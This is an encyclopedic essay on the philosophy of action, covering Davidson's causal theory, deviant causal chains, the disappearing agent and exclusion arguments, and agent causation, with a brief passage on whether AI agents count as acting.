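# Agency and mechanism: whether an agent's actions can be irreducibly its own, and what this means for AI systems

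## Doings, happenings and the standard causal theory of action

The philosophy of action studies what distinguishes doing something from having something happen to you. An agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. The prevailing view is that when a person acts, events and states inside the person cause the movement, and that the person's acting is nothing more than this. A minority think the agent contributes something that no description of these events captures. The dispute began with humans and other animals but now also bears on AI systems.

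Suppose that a woman at a meeting raises her arm to vote, and on another day the same arm shoots up in a spasm. The arm might follow the same path both times, but raising it is a doing, something an agent actively brings about, whereas the spasm is a happening, a change the agent merely undergoes. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if one subtracts the fact that the arm goes up from the fact that one raises it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats this as the classic form of the question. In 1978 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt named it "the problem of action". Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* quotes his description of the task, which is to explain "the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him".

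How a movement looks does not settle whether it is a doing or a happening. The lecture notes *The Problem of Action* describe someone who trips and falls down a flight of stairs, and a second person, Buster, who sees the sympathy this earns and expertly throws himself down them. Kelley applies the same contrast to a squirrel that jumps from a tree and one that someone pushes, and to imagining a sunrise and having the image of one pop into one's head. Acid also "acts" on the metal it erodes, but in a much looser sense, which is not the one in dispute. Nobody supposes that the acid succeeds or fails by its own standards.

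### Davidson's theory

Most discussion starts from Donald Davidson's answer in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose a man comes home after dark and flips the switch in the hall. He wants the hall lit, and he believes that flipping the switch will light it. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief a "primary reason", which shows what counted in favor of the act from the man's own point of view. The desire and belief together cause an intention to flip the switch, and the intention causes his finger to move. According to the standard causal theory, a movement is an action when the agent's mental states cause it in the right way.

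The intention is a later addition to the theory. Davidson at first thought that having an intention was simply having a suitable desire and belief, but he changed his mind in the 1970s. Michael Bratman has since given the usual argument for treating intentions as separate states, which is that desires do not settle what a person will do. A person can want clean teeth and know that this takes a visit to the dentist, yet not set out until he intends to go.

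The man does not know that a burglar in the kitchen sees the light and is frightened by it. On Davidson's account, there is one event here with several true descriptions: "flipping the switch", "lighting the hall" and "alerting the burglar". The man did not alert the burglar intentionally, but doing so was still his action because the same event was intentional under another description. If his arm had jerked in a spasm and struck the switch, the event would not have been intentional under any description, so it would not have been his action.

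Several philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein denied that reasons are causes. They thought that citing a person's reason makes their behaviour intelligible in a way quite unlike citing a cause. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas an intention to signal a turn is not independent of signalling a turn intentionally. Davidson replied that the events must be independent, but their descriptions need not be. For example, a burn counts as a sunburn only if exposure to the sun caused it, yet the exposure and the burn are separate events.

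Davidson's positive argument has held up better than the objection. Suppose that the man also wanted to wake his brother, who was asleep on the hall sofa, and believed that the light would do it. Either desire would have justified flipping the switch, but suppose he flipped it only to see. Something must make it true that he acted for that reason and not the other, and Davidson proposes that the reason he acted for is the one that caused the movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who explain action by goals instead of causes answer that the man would have flipped the switch if the sofa had been empty, and would not have flipped it if the hall had already been bright. That seems right, but it leaves open what makes those conditional statements true, if not some cause at work in the man. The reply that his goals have an irreducible structure of their own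 will persuade few who did not already believe it.

All the causes in Davidson's account are events or states. In event causation, one event or state brings about another, as when a spark starts a fire. This is much of the theory's attraction for anyone who wants human action to fit into the world that the natural sciences describe. If brain states realise the man's desire, belief and intention, a physiologist could in principle follow the chain from them to the nerves and muscles of his hand without meeting any new kind of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the event-causal framework by far the most widely accepted, and connects its popularity with a modest naturalism that posits neither irreducible purposes nor irreducible causation by persisting things.

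### The climber

Davidson himself supplied the example that has troubled the theory most. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. The want and the belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The climber had a reason to let go, and that reason caused his grip to loosen, yet he did not let go intentionally, and on the usual view he did not act at all.

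Philosophers call it causal deviance when the right mental states cause the right movement in the wrong way. Replacing the want and the belief with an intention does not solve the problem. As Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, the story can be retold so that the climber forms the intention to let go before he loses control of his hands. Deviance can also occur after the agent has acted. A would-be killer fires at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally, but he did not kill the victim intentionally. The climber's case is a more serious problem for the theory because it counts the movement of his hands as an action when it was not one.

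So the theory needs the clause "in the right way", but it is hard to say what the clause means. The theory was meant to explain agency in terms of events and the causal relations between them, so it can't use agency to explain the clause. John Bishop, who defends the causal theory, accepts this restriction. In a sentence that Keil quotes, he requires an analysis that "avoids any reference to actions, agent-causation, exercises of control, and the like". It is true that the climber's hands were not under his control, but saying so uses the notion that the theory was meant to explain.

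One response is to leave the problem to science. Alvin Goldman thought it unfair to ask philosophers how wants and beliefs normally produce movement, since the answer belongs to neurophysiology. Keil objects that there is no natural line between normal and deviant chains, just as no physical property makes an effect of a drug a side effect; side effects are the ones nobody wanted. Someone must sort the chains into intentional and unintentional before a physiologist can look for what the deviant ones have in common. This is a good point about the order of inquiry, but it does not show that the physiologist would find nothing. Keil allows that cases like the climber's may involve a recognisable fault in the motor system, as Alfred Mele has suggested.

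Another proposal allows no gap between the mental state and the start of the bodily process, so that nervousness cannot intervene. According to Keil, this excludes too much, since many intentional actions involve some delay between the mental state and the movement.

Bishop, Christopher Peacocke and others look instead at how the movement would have varied. When someone lets go of a rope on purpose, the movement is sensitive to what the task requires, so the hands would open differently if the rope were stickier. The climber's hands would have slackened in the same way whatever the rope was like. This condition separates the two cases using only patterns of dependence between states and movements. Keil objects that such patterns go beyond Davidson's sparse notion of causation, on which one event either causes another or does not, however the events are described. That counts against Davidson's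 version, but not against a causal theory that builds patterns of dependence into causation. It is still unclear which patterns suffice, because the body has many feedback mechanisms that adjust to circumstances, and most of what they do is not action by the person.

Frankfurt thought that causal theorists were wrong to explain action by what comes before it. In a passage quoted in the slides *Frankfurt’s Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*, he wrote that a person who is acting is "necessarily in touch with the movements of his body", and that no account of what came before the movement can explain this. He held that an action is behaviour the agent guides while it is happening. The slides reply that a causal theory need not be limited to what came before. For example, a swimmer's intention to cross the Channel keeps her swimming, and if she drops it she climbs aboard the boat.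 But Frankfurt saw that guided movement is not always something the agent does. When the light fades, a mechanism in the body guides the widening of a person's pupils, but the person does not widen them. A theory of guidance must therefore say when the guidance belongs to the agent and not just to some part of the agent, which is nearly the same problem as saying what makes a movement an action.

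Davidson despaired "of spelling out" the way in which attitudes must cause an action. He thought that conditions strict enough to exclude every deviant chain would amount to an exact law, by which given mental states always lead to an intentional action of a given type, and he believed that no exact laws connect the mental with the physical. Later writers have been more hopeful but have not reached agreement. *Explicating agency*, a paper on visual attention, reports that philosophers still regard the challenge as wide open.

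The climber example refutes any theory on which a movement counts as an action simply because the right mental states cause it. But the example does not show that ordinary letting go involves anything besides events and states. Nobody can give exact conditions for a storm either, and nobody concludes that storms contain anything besides moving air and water. Still, people who try to repair the theory keep appealing to control or guidance, and its opponents can fairly ask whether that is because the agent's control is basic.

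### Freedom, responsibility and the two views

The problem of action is easily confused with the problem of free will, which has its own terms. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Indeterminism is the thesis that determinism is false, so that the same past and the same laws leave more than one future possible. Compatibilists hold that people could act freely even if determinism were true. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, hold that free action is incompatible with determinism and that people do sometimes act freely, so they conclude that determinism is false.

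The standard causal theory is compatible with both determinism and indeterminism, since an intention can cause a movement whether causes determine their effects or only make them more likely. Learning whether determinism is true would not solve Frankfurt's problem. If chance events in the nerves set off the spasm in the woman's arm, the spasm would still be something that happened to her.

Whether something acts, whether it acts freely and whether it is responsible are three different questions. They are easily confused because, as Ferrero observes in *Action*, actions are both the main manifestations of our freedom and the main targets of moral assessment. A cat that stalks a bird is acting, but hardly anyone thinks it is to blame. A cashier who empties the till at gunpoint acts intentionally, but not freely in the ordinary sense. A night watchman who falls asleep may be responsible for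 a burglary even though no action of his contributed to it.

Philosophers dispute even the link between responsibility and the ability to do otherwise. Frankfurt imagined a man who takes a drug because he wants its effects, unaware that he is addicted and that the addiction would have made him take it anyway. The man could not have avoided taking the drug, but the addiction played no part in what he did. Greenspan concludes from such cases that responsibility depends on what actually explains the act.

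Wallace, in *Agency*, divides the standard view of action into two claims. The first is that an event is an action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The second is that the agent's causal role is nothing over and above the contribution of those states. This second claim is the reductive view, on which an agent's acting consists only in events and states in the agent causing what happens. Most of Davidson's followers aimed for such a reduction, but Davidson himself, given his doubts about deviant causal chains, never claimed to have achieved one.

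The non-reductive view denies that the agent's contribution consists in such events and states. In its best-known version, the agent itself, a persisting thing rather than an event, causes what it does. Another version, volitionism, traces action to acts of will that are uncaused and are by nature doings. Volitionism is hard to reconcile with the brain, where, as far as anyone knows, every event has at least a partial cause. Supporters of the non-reductive view can accept that a great deal goes on in the woman's brain when she votes. They disagree with supporters of the reductive view about whether a complete account of that activity would already include her raising her arm.

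The two views can disagree about whether a machine acts, which matters in practice because companies now sell "AI agents". These are AI systems, usually language models with access to tools, that pursue a goal over many steps. Calling them agents does not settle whether they act in the sense in which a vote is an action and a spasm is not. On the standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the capacity to act consists in having the right functional organisation, meaning states that play the parts of desire, belief and intention and that would cause the right movements in the right way. The theory does not require a biological body, so whether an AI system meets it depends on what states the system has and what they do. If the non-reductive view is correct, a system might have all of that organisation and still not act.

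## The disappearing agent argument

Some philosophers object that the standard causal theory describes a series of events inside the woman who raises her arm to vote, and leaves out the woman herself. The name of this objection, the disappearing agent argument, seems to go back to David Velleman's 1992 paper *What Happens When Someone Acts?*

Velleman complained that in the standard theory, reasons cause an intention and the intention causes bodily movements, but nobody does anything. He wrote that "the person serves merely as the arena for these events" (quoted in Clarke, *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*). Velleman thought that a person who acts does at least two things. She forms an intention under the influence of her reasons, and then she moves her limbs to carry it out. She does neither if the reasons produce the intention and the intention moves her limbs.

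Velleman nonetheless conceded that the theory gives sufficient conditions for action. He thought that it fitted lesser cases, such as weak-willed action, and missed only what he called "full-blooded" human action. Jennifer Hornsby goes further in *Agency and Actions* (2004), where she holds that "the standard story is not a story of agency at all" and that adding further mental states to it cannot help.

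### The general argument

The argument against all event-causal theories of action has three premises:

1. When someone acts, that person causes something to happen.
2. According to the standard theory, the person's mental states and events cause it.
3. If the mental states and events cause it, the person does not.

It follows that if the standard theory were true, nobody would ever act. Few people would deny that agents cause things, and the standard theory holds that mental states do too. The premise that needs defending is that if mental states cause something, the person cannot also cause it. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, calls this the exclusion assumption and finds it in much of the literature. Richard Taylor, for example, thought that if he himself caused something, no event or state distinct from him could be its real cause. Alvin Goldman asked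 how an agent could cause his acts if his wants and beliefs caused them, but answered that both could.

Hornsby also has arguments that do not depend on this assumption. One person decides that she shouldn't take a chocolate and keeps her arm still. Another does not want to be disturbed and lets the telephone ring. Each does something intentionally, and a desire explains it, but there is no bodily movement for the desire to cause. In another example, a woman who wants revenge on a producer might spoil his show by drugging the leading performer or by staying at home. Her desire would explain what she did equally well in either case. Hornsby concludes that citing a desire explains why a person did something, and never why an event occurred.

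These cases refute the claim that every exercise of agency is a bodily movement, but the reductive view does not need that claim. States have effects too, and can keep things as they are, so a supporter can say that the first woman's intention keeps her arm where it is.

Hornsby's most direct argument is that anyone who looks for agency in a chain of events will reach a conclusion like David Hume's. Hume learned from anatomy that the will acts first on nerves, muscles and "animal spirits", and only through them on the limbs. He inferred that we have the power to move certain animal spirits but not our limbs. This does not follow from the anatomy. A man who sets off the right events in his nerves raises his arm by doing so, just as a man who flips a switch lights the hall. Hornsby could fairly answer that "a man who sets off the right events" already assumes an agent, and that the standard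 theory has not justified that assumption. The dispute then returns to whether the states' causing something can amount to the man's causing it.

### Velleman's substitute for the agent

Velleman looked for something in the mind that performs the functions of the agent, because he did not want to add a new kind of cause. He compared the problem to the mind–body problem, in which a philosopher who thinks that mental states are physical looks for something in the body that performs the functions of the mind.

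Velleman described that work as intervening among competing motives. A person can stand back from any of her motives, ask whether it gives her a good reason to act, and add her own weight to the one that she judges to offer the better reason. Velleman proposed that this added weight is itself the force of a motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Suppose a man wants to go on drinking and also wants to be fit to drive, and the first want is slightly stronger. He judges that the second gives him the better reason. His desire to act in accordance with reasons then joins the second want, and together they outweigh the first, so to an observer, the man has intervened among his own motives.

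Velleman's proposal depends on the motive being the desire to act on reasons. A person can stand back from ambition, for example, and ask whether to act on it. But the desire to act on reasons drives that questioning, so he cannot stand back from it while he is deliberating. Velleman called this desire "functionally identical" to the agent, meaning that it does what we ordinarily say the agent does.

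Other philosophers have proposed different stand-ins for the agent, such as the desires a person wants to have (Frankfurt), the values she judges by (Gary Watson), or a policy about which of her desires to treat as giving reasons (Michael Bratman). Hornsby objects that hardly anyone has policies of that kind. She also doubts that a person's self-determination switches on when a special state produces an action, since most of what a self-determined adult does in a day is quite ordinary. In *Agency and Alienation*, also from 2004, she rejects the search for a stand-in and says that we should instead recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits.

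Wallace thinks that a reductive theory must explain both how causal processes can amount to the exercise of an ability and why the person who contains these processes counts as the one exercising it. Theorists have worked hard on the first question and said very little about the second. This seems right about Velleman. He claims only that a desire plays the agent's part, so it is no objection that a woman is not a desire. But if the complaint was that something in her was acting in her place, choosing a more suitable part of her does not obviously answer it.

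### The states' acting as the agent's acting

A simpler reply is that the agent was never missing. Laura Ekstrom holds that an agent's exercise of her ability to decide for reasons consists in certain of her attitudes causing the decision. On this view, nothing needs to stand in for the agent, because her attitudes can cause the decision without displacing her.

Clarke's examples from outside the theory of action support this. Water dissolves sugar, and a wrecking ball knocks down a wall. Even if the fundamental cause of the wall's fall is an event, the ball's striking it at a certain speed, the ball still knocked down the wall, and nobody worries that the ball has disappeared. Clarke argues that if causation in general is causation by events, there is a strong presumption that causation by agents also consists in causation by events. A defender of the disappearing agent argument would have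 to find something about action that overturns this presumption.

The reply needs some care, because not every event involving a person is something the person does. If someone shoves a man into a vase and it breaks, an event involving the man broke it, but he did not act. The event must be of the right kind and must cause its effect in the right way, which the climber's case showed to be hard to define. Clarke does not think the reply requires a definition. Even if agent causation resists definition, every instance of it may be fully realised in causation by events or states. Here, A realises B when, on a given occasion, B's presence consists in A's presence. Different processes might realise agent causation in different cases, which would explain why a single definition is so hard to find.

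This is the best answer to the general argument because it removes the rivalry between the person and her states that the exclusion assumption depends on. Wallace can still say that people ordinarily find it incredible that their own acting is nothing more than what certain mental states do. But they might also be surprised to learn what the wrecking ball's action consists in, so their incredulity may be weak evidence against the view.

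### Pereboom's argument

Derk Pereboom's argument of the same name, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, has a narrower target, event-causal libertarianism. According to this theory, only events cause actions, but they do so without determining them, and some such indeterminacy is necessary for the freedom that responsibility requires. Pereboom means responsibility in the strong "basic desert" sense, in which a person deserves blame or praise just because of what she did, given that she understood its moral status, and not because blaming or praising her would do any good.

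An example from Robert Kane fits the argument well. A businesswoman on her way to work comes across someone who is being assaulted. She has moral reasons to stop and help and self-interested reasons to hurry on. Suppose that the two sets of motives are exactly equal in strength, so that each decision has a probability of one half, and that she decides to stop. Pereboom's argument then runs:

1. The events before her decision, including her having the motives she had, made stopping and hurrying on equally probable.
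2. So those events did not settle which decision she would make.
3. According to event-causal libertarianism, nothing except events is causally relevant to the decision.
4. So nothing settled which decision she would make, and in particular she did not.
5. A person is responsible for a decision, in the basic-desert sense, only if she settles whether she makes it.

The conclusion is that she is not responsible for deciding to stop. Pereboom uses "settling" to mean an exercise of control in which the agent both determines which option occurs, though not necessarily by causing it, and makes the difference as to which one occurs.

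In the businesswoman's case, her concern for the victim and her belief that stopping would help cause her decision to stop. Her wish to be on time and her belief that stopping would delay her were equally likely to cause the opposite decision. Nothing about either pair explains why she decided to stop rather than go on. Peter van Inwagen imagined God rolling back the universe and letting such a moment happen again. If God did this a hundred times, the woman would stop about fifty times, and nothing about her or her situation beforehand would distinguish those fifty from the rest. Even odds make the problem vivid, but her motives would still leave her decision open if the odds were seventy to thirty.

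Pereboom argues that the woman lacks a certain control over what she does. Unlike Hornsby, he does not need to deny that she acts, and Clarke has suggested that "fading agent" would be a better name than "disappearing agent".

The same example is a problem for Velleman. If the reasons for stopping and for hurrying on are equal, the desire to act in accordance with the best reasons favours neither. So if that desire plays the woman's role, she cannot settle the matter, although intuitively she can. Čeč, in *The Disappearing Agent*, agrees, following Jason Runyan. In a real tie, every desire has already been weighed, including any desire to act on one's reasons, so none is left to break the tie. Velleman could reply that a person who cares about reasons has a good reason to choose something rather than dither while the victim suffers. But this would explain only why she makes a choice, not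 why she chooses to stop.

Pereboom does not rely much on this point. A determinist can say that exact ties almost never arise, and that a person who faces one can use some mental equivalent of rolling dice. For this reason, Pereboom considers the general argument weaker than his own.

### Mele's and Clarke's replies

Mark Balaguer argues that in every replay of such a case it is still the agent who chooses, consciously and on purpose, and nothing outside her own reasons and thought influences the choice. He thinks nobody could want more control than this over a decision between evenly matched options.

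Alfred Mele similarly insists that agents make decisions and events do not. In his example, Sam sinks many free throws, but Sam's intentions, beliefs and skills cannot sink free throws, alone or in combination. Pereboom accepts this as a remark about how we speak. But someone who thinks that all causation is event causation must still say which events make it true that Sam sank the shot, or that the woman decided to stop. In her case, those events are her motives' causing the decision, and they left the outcome open. Mele's remark does not answer that point, but it does cast doubt on the inference from her motives' failure to settle the outcome to her own failure to settle it.

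Clarke disputes that step. Libertarians hold that nothing before a free decision determines it, so they will naturally say that the matter is settled only when the decision is made. At that moment the woman decides to stop. Settling a question ordinarily means resolving it conclusively, and once she has decided, she can do nothing more to resolve whether she makes that decision, so she settles the question by making the decision.

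To rule this out, Pereboom needs a principle linking the agent to the events. Clarke suggests on his behalf that if an agent's causing something consists in certain prior events causing it, then the agent settles a matter only if those events settle it. Clarke thinks this principle is false, though it looks plausible. Suppose that the woman's decision is her causing herself to intend to stop, and that this consists in her motives causing the intention. She could have had the motives without forming the intention, so the motives alone do not settle anything. But the motives could not have caused the intention without her deciding, because their causing it is her decision. Pereboom could stipulate that settling requires fundamental causation by the agent, meaning causation that does not consist in causation by anything else. Event-causal libertarians would then deny that responsibility requires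 settling.

Pereboom answers that settling is an exercise of control, and that event-causal theorists themselves regard control as causal. A decision does not cause itself, so its occurrence cannot be how the woman controls whether it occurs. If these theorists say instead that she controls the decision merely by being its subject, they give up their causal view of control.

Clarke's position in this exchange is stronger. If control over a decision always had to come from something that fixes it in advance, no one could control an undetermined decision, and the argument's mention of events would add nothing. Pereboom's proposed remedy, making the agent herself the cause, does not help, because she could have been there with all her powers and not decided to stop. On his view, her exercising the power one way rather than the other settles what she decides, which is very close to what Clarke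 says about deciding. In an important concession, Pereboom does not claim that his argument works against the view that agents are causes and that their causing is constituted by causation by events but not reducible to it. Clarke concludes that saving the argument requires showing that event-causal theories do not provide for decisions at all. Showing this would require the general argument.

### Present luck

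Philosophers often treat Pereboom's argument as a version of an older worry about luck. In Christopher Franklin's summary, nothing about the agent settles the decision, so the decision is a matter of luck. Čeč also classes the argument as a luck objection. Clarke thinks this conflates two problems.

He sets out the problem of present luck with a case in which the businesswoman's motives need not be balanced. Suppose she thinks carefully, judges it best to stop at once, and decides to stop. If her decision was undetermined, there is a possible world with the same laws and the same past, including the same judgment, in which she decides to hurry on. Nothing about her up to that moment explains the difference between the two worlds. The difference therefore seems to be just luck, and it is hard to see how she could be responsible for a decision that is due to luck.

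Even if she settles the matter in both worlds, she settles it differently in each, and this difference seems no less lucky than before. The same is true if the agent causes her decision as a substance, with a power that no law of nature governs. So a theory could satisfy Pereboom's requirement and still face the problem of luck. Pereboom replies that if the agent causes one decision in one world and not in the other, the difference is not luck, because her control consists in causing the decision, though he admits that this is controversial. Even if he is right, showing it takes a further argument, so Clarke is correct to treat the two problems as separate.

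Čeč advises event-causal libertarians to reject Pereboom's notion of settling and accept that torn decisions are somewhat arbitrary. This is a smaller concession than it sounds, since people who have just made such a decision often say that it could have gone either way. Both problems arise only for undetermined decisions, and a supporter of the reductive view need not believe that there are any.

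### The exclusion problem

The general argument closely resembles a problem in the philosophy of mind. Suppose that a person reaches for a cup, and that events in her brain and nerves are sufficient to make her arm move as it does. It is then unclear what her intention could add. The American philosopher Jaegwon Kim used this problem against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical properties and are not identical with them, but are still causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes it as the leading objection to that view. Despite the name, a non-reductive physicalist may still hold the reductive view of agency.

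Himmelreich argues that the two problems have the same structure. In each, three claims are inconsistent with an exclusion principle, which in his version is that nothing has causes at two levels.

| | Exclusion problem | Disappearing agent problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-level causes | Physiological events cause bodily movements | Mental states and events cause the results of actions |
| Distinctness | Mental states depend on physiological ones but are distinct from them | Agents are distinct from their mental states and at a different level |
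| Higher-level causes | Mental states cause some bodily movements | Agents cause the results of their actions |

For each problem, a philosopher can deny one of the three claims or the exclusion principle. Taylor denied that mental states cause the results of actions. On Velleman's proposal, the agent and her states are not at different levels, much as some philosophers of mind identify mental states with brain states. One can also deny that agents are causes, or say that they are causes of another kind. Dretske, for instance, distinguished structuring causes from triggering causes. Himmelreich observes that rejecting the exclusion principle is a familiar answer to Kim but has received much less attention as an answer to Taylor and Hornsby.

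People also use the principle in opposite directions. Philosophers of mind usually start with the brain and infer that the mind does nothing, whereas Taylor started with the agent and inferred that the mental states do nothing. If both sides accept the principle, each will think that its own causes exclude the other's, and neither can persuade the other. Himmelreich allows that the analogy has limits, since it is clear enough what it means to describe a brain at the level of neurons or the level of intentions, but much less clear what kind of thing an agent is or how it depends on the level below. He also sets Pereboom's argument aside as a different problem.

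### Causes as difference-makers

Kim's argument seems to need no particular theory of causation. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, show that it depends on one after all. They understand a cause as something whose presence or absence makes a difference to whether the effect occurs. One property, F, is a difference-making cause of another, G, when both of these statements are true:

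- if F were present, G would be present;
- if F were absent, G would be absent.

To evaluate such statements, one considers the situations where F is present that are most similar to the actual one, and the most similar situations where F is absent. List and Menzies let several situations count as equally similar to the actual one. Otherwise, the statement about F's presence would be trivially true whenever F and G both occur.

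Under these conditions, a cause must be specific enough to ensure its effect, but no more specific than that. For example, a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 milligrams or more, but not at lower doses. A patient takes exactly 150 milligrams and recovers. The cause of the recovery is a dose of at least 150 milligrams. A dose above 50 is not specific enough, since a patient who took 100 would have stayed ill. Because a patient who took 200 would also have recovered, a dose of exactly 150 is too specific.

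List and Menzies apply this to experiments by Richard Andersen and his colleagues, who recorded the activity of neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program could use the recordings to predict, with 67.5 per cent accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The signals were average firing rates, and many different sequences of individual firings give the same average. So many different patterns of firing in single neurons can realise a monkey's intention to reach for a particular piece of fruit.

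A simplified case shows what follows. Suppose that a monkey intends to reach for the fruit on its left, and that three patterns of firing, N1, N2 and N3, would each realise this intention. A fourth pattern, N4, realises an intention to reach right. On this occasion the pattern is N1, and the monkey reaches left. These are the relevantly similar situations:

| Firing pattern | Intends to reach left | Reaches left |
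|---|---|---|
| N1 (actual) | Yes | Yes |
| N2 | Yes | Yes |
| N3 | Yes | Yes |
| N4 | No | No |

The intention passes the test for making a difference to the movement, and N1 fails it, although N1 was sufficient for the movement. The monkey reaches left when it has the intention and does not when it lacks the intention, as with N4. N1 meets the condition about presence, because the monkey reaches left when N1 occurs, but it fails the condition about absence. If N1 had not occurred, the most similar situations would be those with N2 or N3, which differ from the actual one only in the timing of a few firings, whereas N4 would require a different intention. With N2 or N3, the monkey still reaches left. N2 and N3 would fail in the same way if either had been the actual pattern.

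If causes are difference-makers, it is therefore false that a sufficient physical cause always excludes a mental one, as Kim's principle claims. List and Menzies also consider a revised principle, that no effect has difference-making causes at both the mental and the physical level. Whether this holds depends on the case. It holds for the monkey, but there the intention excludes the pattern N1 rather than the reverse. If the slightest departure from N1 would have stopped the movement even though the monkey kept its intention, both the intention and N1 could have been difference-makers.

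Someone who thinks of causing as producing will object that N1 produced the movement by sending signals to the muscles, and that what would have happened with N2 is irrelevant. The average firing rate that goes with the intention would also pass the test, so a neuroscientist could name a difference-making cause without mentioning intentions. Still, the result does not depend on every detail of List and Menzies's account. Beebee is "pretty confident" that some defence of this sort succeeds, and thinks the most likely is James Woodward's, which also treats causes as difference-makers.

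The reply allows an explanation that mentions a person's intention to be causal even though events in her neurons were sufficient for the movement. List has since applied the test to AI systems, where the lower level consists of computations.

Himmelreich tries to take the same step one level higher, so that the agent, rather than her particular mental states, is the difference-making cause of what she does. This works only if the result occurs in all the closest situations where the agent is present, including some in which she has different mental states. But the woman at the meeting might easily have been there and kept her arm down, so a variable that stands for her presence fails this condition. It would pass if she were the sort of person who would have voted for the motion from one motive or another, and then it would be informative to say that she made the difference, rather than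 the motive she happened to have. Himmelreich calls his answers speculative, and on the one he prefers, an agent is a bundle of properties that consists partly of mental states.

A supporter of the reductive view can accept all of this, because the intention that makes the difference is itself one of the agent's states. To show that an agent is more than her states, someone would need a case in which all the states were the same and the agent still made a difference. List and Menzies cannot supply one with the difference-making reply, because on the view they defend, nothing changes at the higher level unless something changes at the lower.

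## The agent itself as a cause

On the best-known version of the non-reductive view, the woman who raises her arm to vote causes the movement herself, and her causing it does not consist in any event's causing it. She is a substance, which in philosophy means a thing that persists through time and undergoes changes, like a stone or the sun. A substance cannot be an effect, although events that involve it can. So if a chain of causes leads back to the woman, and not to an event in her, it stops there.

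An agent can cause something without acting, as when a man is shoved into a vase and breaks it. Clarke notes in *Agent Causation and the Phenomenology of Agency* that philosophers commonly reserve the term "agent causation" for what an agent causes in exercising a capacity to act. Supporters of the standard theory can accept that agent causation exists in this sense. Roderick Chisholm, a prominent defender of the non-reductive view, recognized this and wrote in 1978 that philosophers should ask whether agent causation reduces to event causation, not whether it exists.

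### Reducing the concept and reducing the thing

The simplest proposal for a reduction covers substances of every kind:

*A substance S causes an event E if and only if some event that involves S causes E.*

For example, the sun causes a sunburn because an event involving the sun, its emission of ultraviolet radiation, causes the burn. But the schema is too broad to define action, because the man's crash into the vase is also an event involving him. It would again need the clause "in the right way".

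Someone who offers such a schema may be making a claim about the concept of action, that the meaning of "she raised her arm" can be stated entirely in terms of events. Or they may be making a claim about action itself, that whenever a woman raises her arm, her raising it consists in some events causing others. Facts about meaning cannot establish the second claim, because it depends on what causation is. The second claim could also be true even if the first were false. Similarly, nobody can define a payment in terms of coins, paper and electronic signals, but every payment consists in something that happens to such things. John Bishop thinks the standard theory needs only the claim about action itself.

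Chisholm's remark does not separate these claims. A defender of the non-reductive view must show that acting does not consist in events, not just that action cannot be defined in terms of them.

### Reid, Chisholm and O'Connor

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held an agent-causal theory in 1788, and Chisholm returned to the idea in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, such theories hold that an agent causes a free decision, or some event within it, and that no earlier events determine that the agent does so. Until recently, most proponents believed that events and states do all the causing in the rest of nature, which committed them to a second kind of causation that occurs only when agents act. Richard Taylor accepted this second kind of causation but admitted that it was strange.

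In *Agent causation*, Timothy O'Connor describes people as "not wholly moved movers" and tries to make agent causation less strange by treating it and event causation as two kinds of one basic notion, the production of an effect. His argument is aimed at people who reject the Humean view that causation is only patterns among events, and who think that a cause really produces its effect. They already accept production as basic, so they can't reject agent causation merely because nobody can analyse it. This seems right, but it shows at most that the idea makes sense, not that agent causation exists.

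On O'Connor's account, an agent's decision is her causing herself to have an intention, not something else that she causes. Her reasons guide the decision without causing it, and how they do so needs explaining.

### Steward's two-way powers

Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, starts from animals rather than free will. She thinks an agent has a two-way power, a power to do something or not to do it. The woman at the meeting may firmly intend to vote, but her intention does not raise her arm. She has to raise it, and until she does, it remains open whether she will. She settles the matter when she acts. If the past and the laws of nature had already fixed how her arm would move, she would have nothing to settle. Steward concludes that determinism is incompatible with all agency, not just free or responsible agency.

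Steward extends this two-way power to many animals. A bored cat that spots a mouse in the grass may be unable to keep from stalking it, but it can still take one route or another, go faster or slower, and crouch here or there. Its two-way power is over the particular movements that make up the stalking. She does not infer that cats are responsible for anything.

Steward's evidence is mainly about how people think. Very young infants already treat some of the things around them as sources of their own motion. This develops into a way of thinking that Steward calls the agency scheme, which she believes includes two-way powers. She argues that the scheme probably evolved because it was useful, and that the simplest explanation of its usefulness is that animals really do work differently from inanimate things. But the scheme would be just as useful if an animal's movements depended on inner states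 that an observer could not see, because the observer would still benefit from treating the animal as able to act or not. Steward also accepts that physicists might show that determinism is true, and says she would then have to withdraw her claim.

She has a better answer to the charge that agent causation is mysterious. Her agents are animals, which nobody doubts exist. She also holds that an action is an agent's causing of something, such as a movement of the body, and that the agent does not cause the action itself. If agents caused their actions, one could ask how, and the answer "by acting" would start an infinite regress.

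This still requires the whole animal to affect its own parts, and one might think that the parts alone cause everything it does. Steward replies with a case from Aristotle, in which a man goes to a well for a drink and meets the ruffians who kill him. His presence and theirs may each have sufficient causes, yet there may be no explanation of why they were there together. But when someone types a paragraph, her fingers must be over the right keys, her eyes on the screen and her back upright, all while she thinks of what to say, and it can't be a coincidence that all this happens together. Steward thinks that a complete list of earlier neural events would only replace one apparent coincidence with another. On Steward's view, the explanation must mention a higher-level system whose function is to coordinate the lower ones, and the animal is the highest such system.

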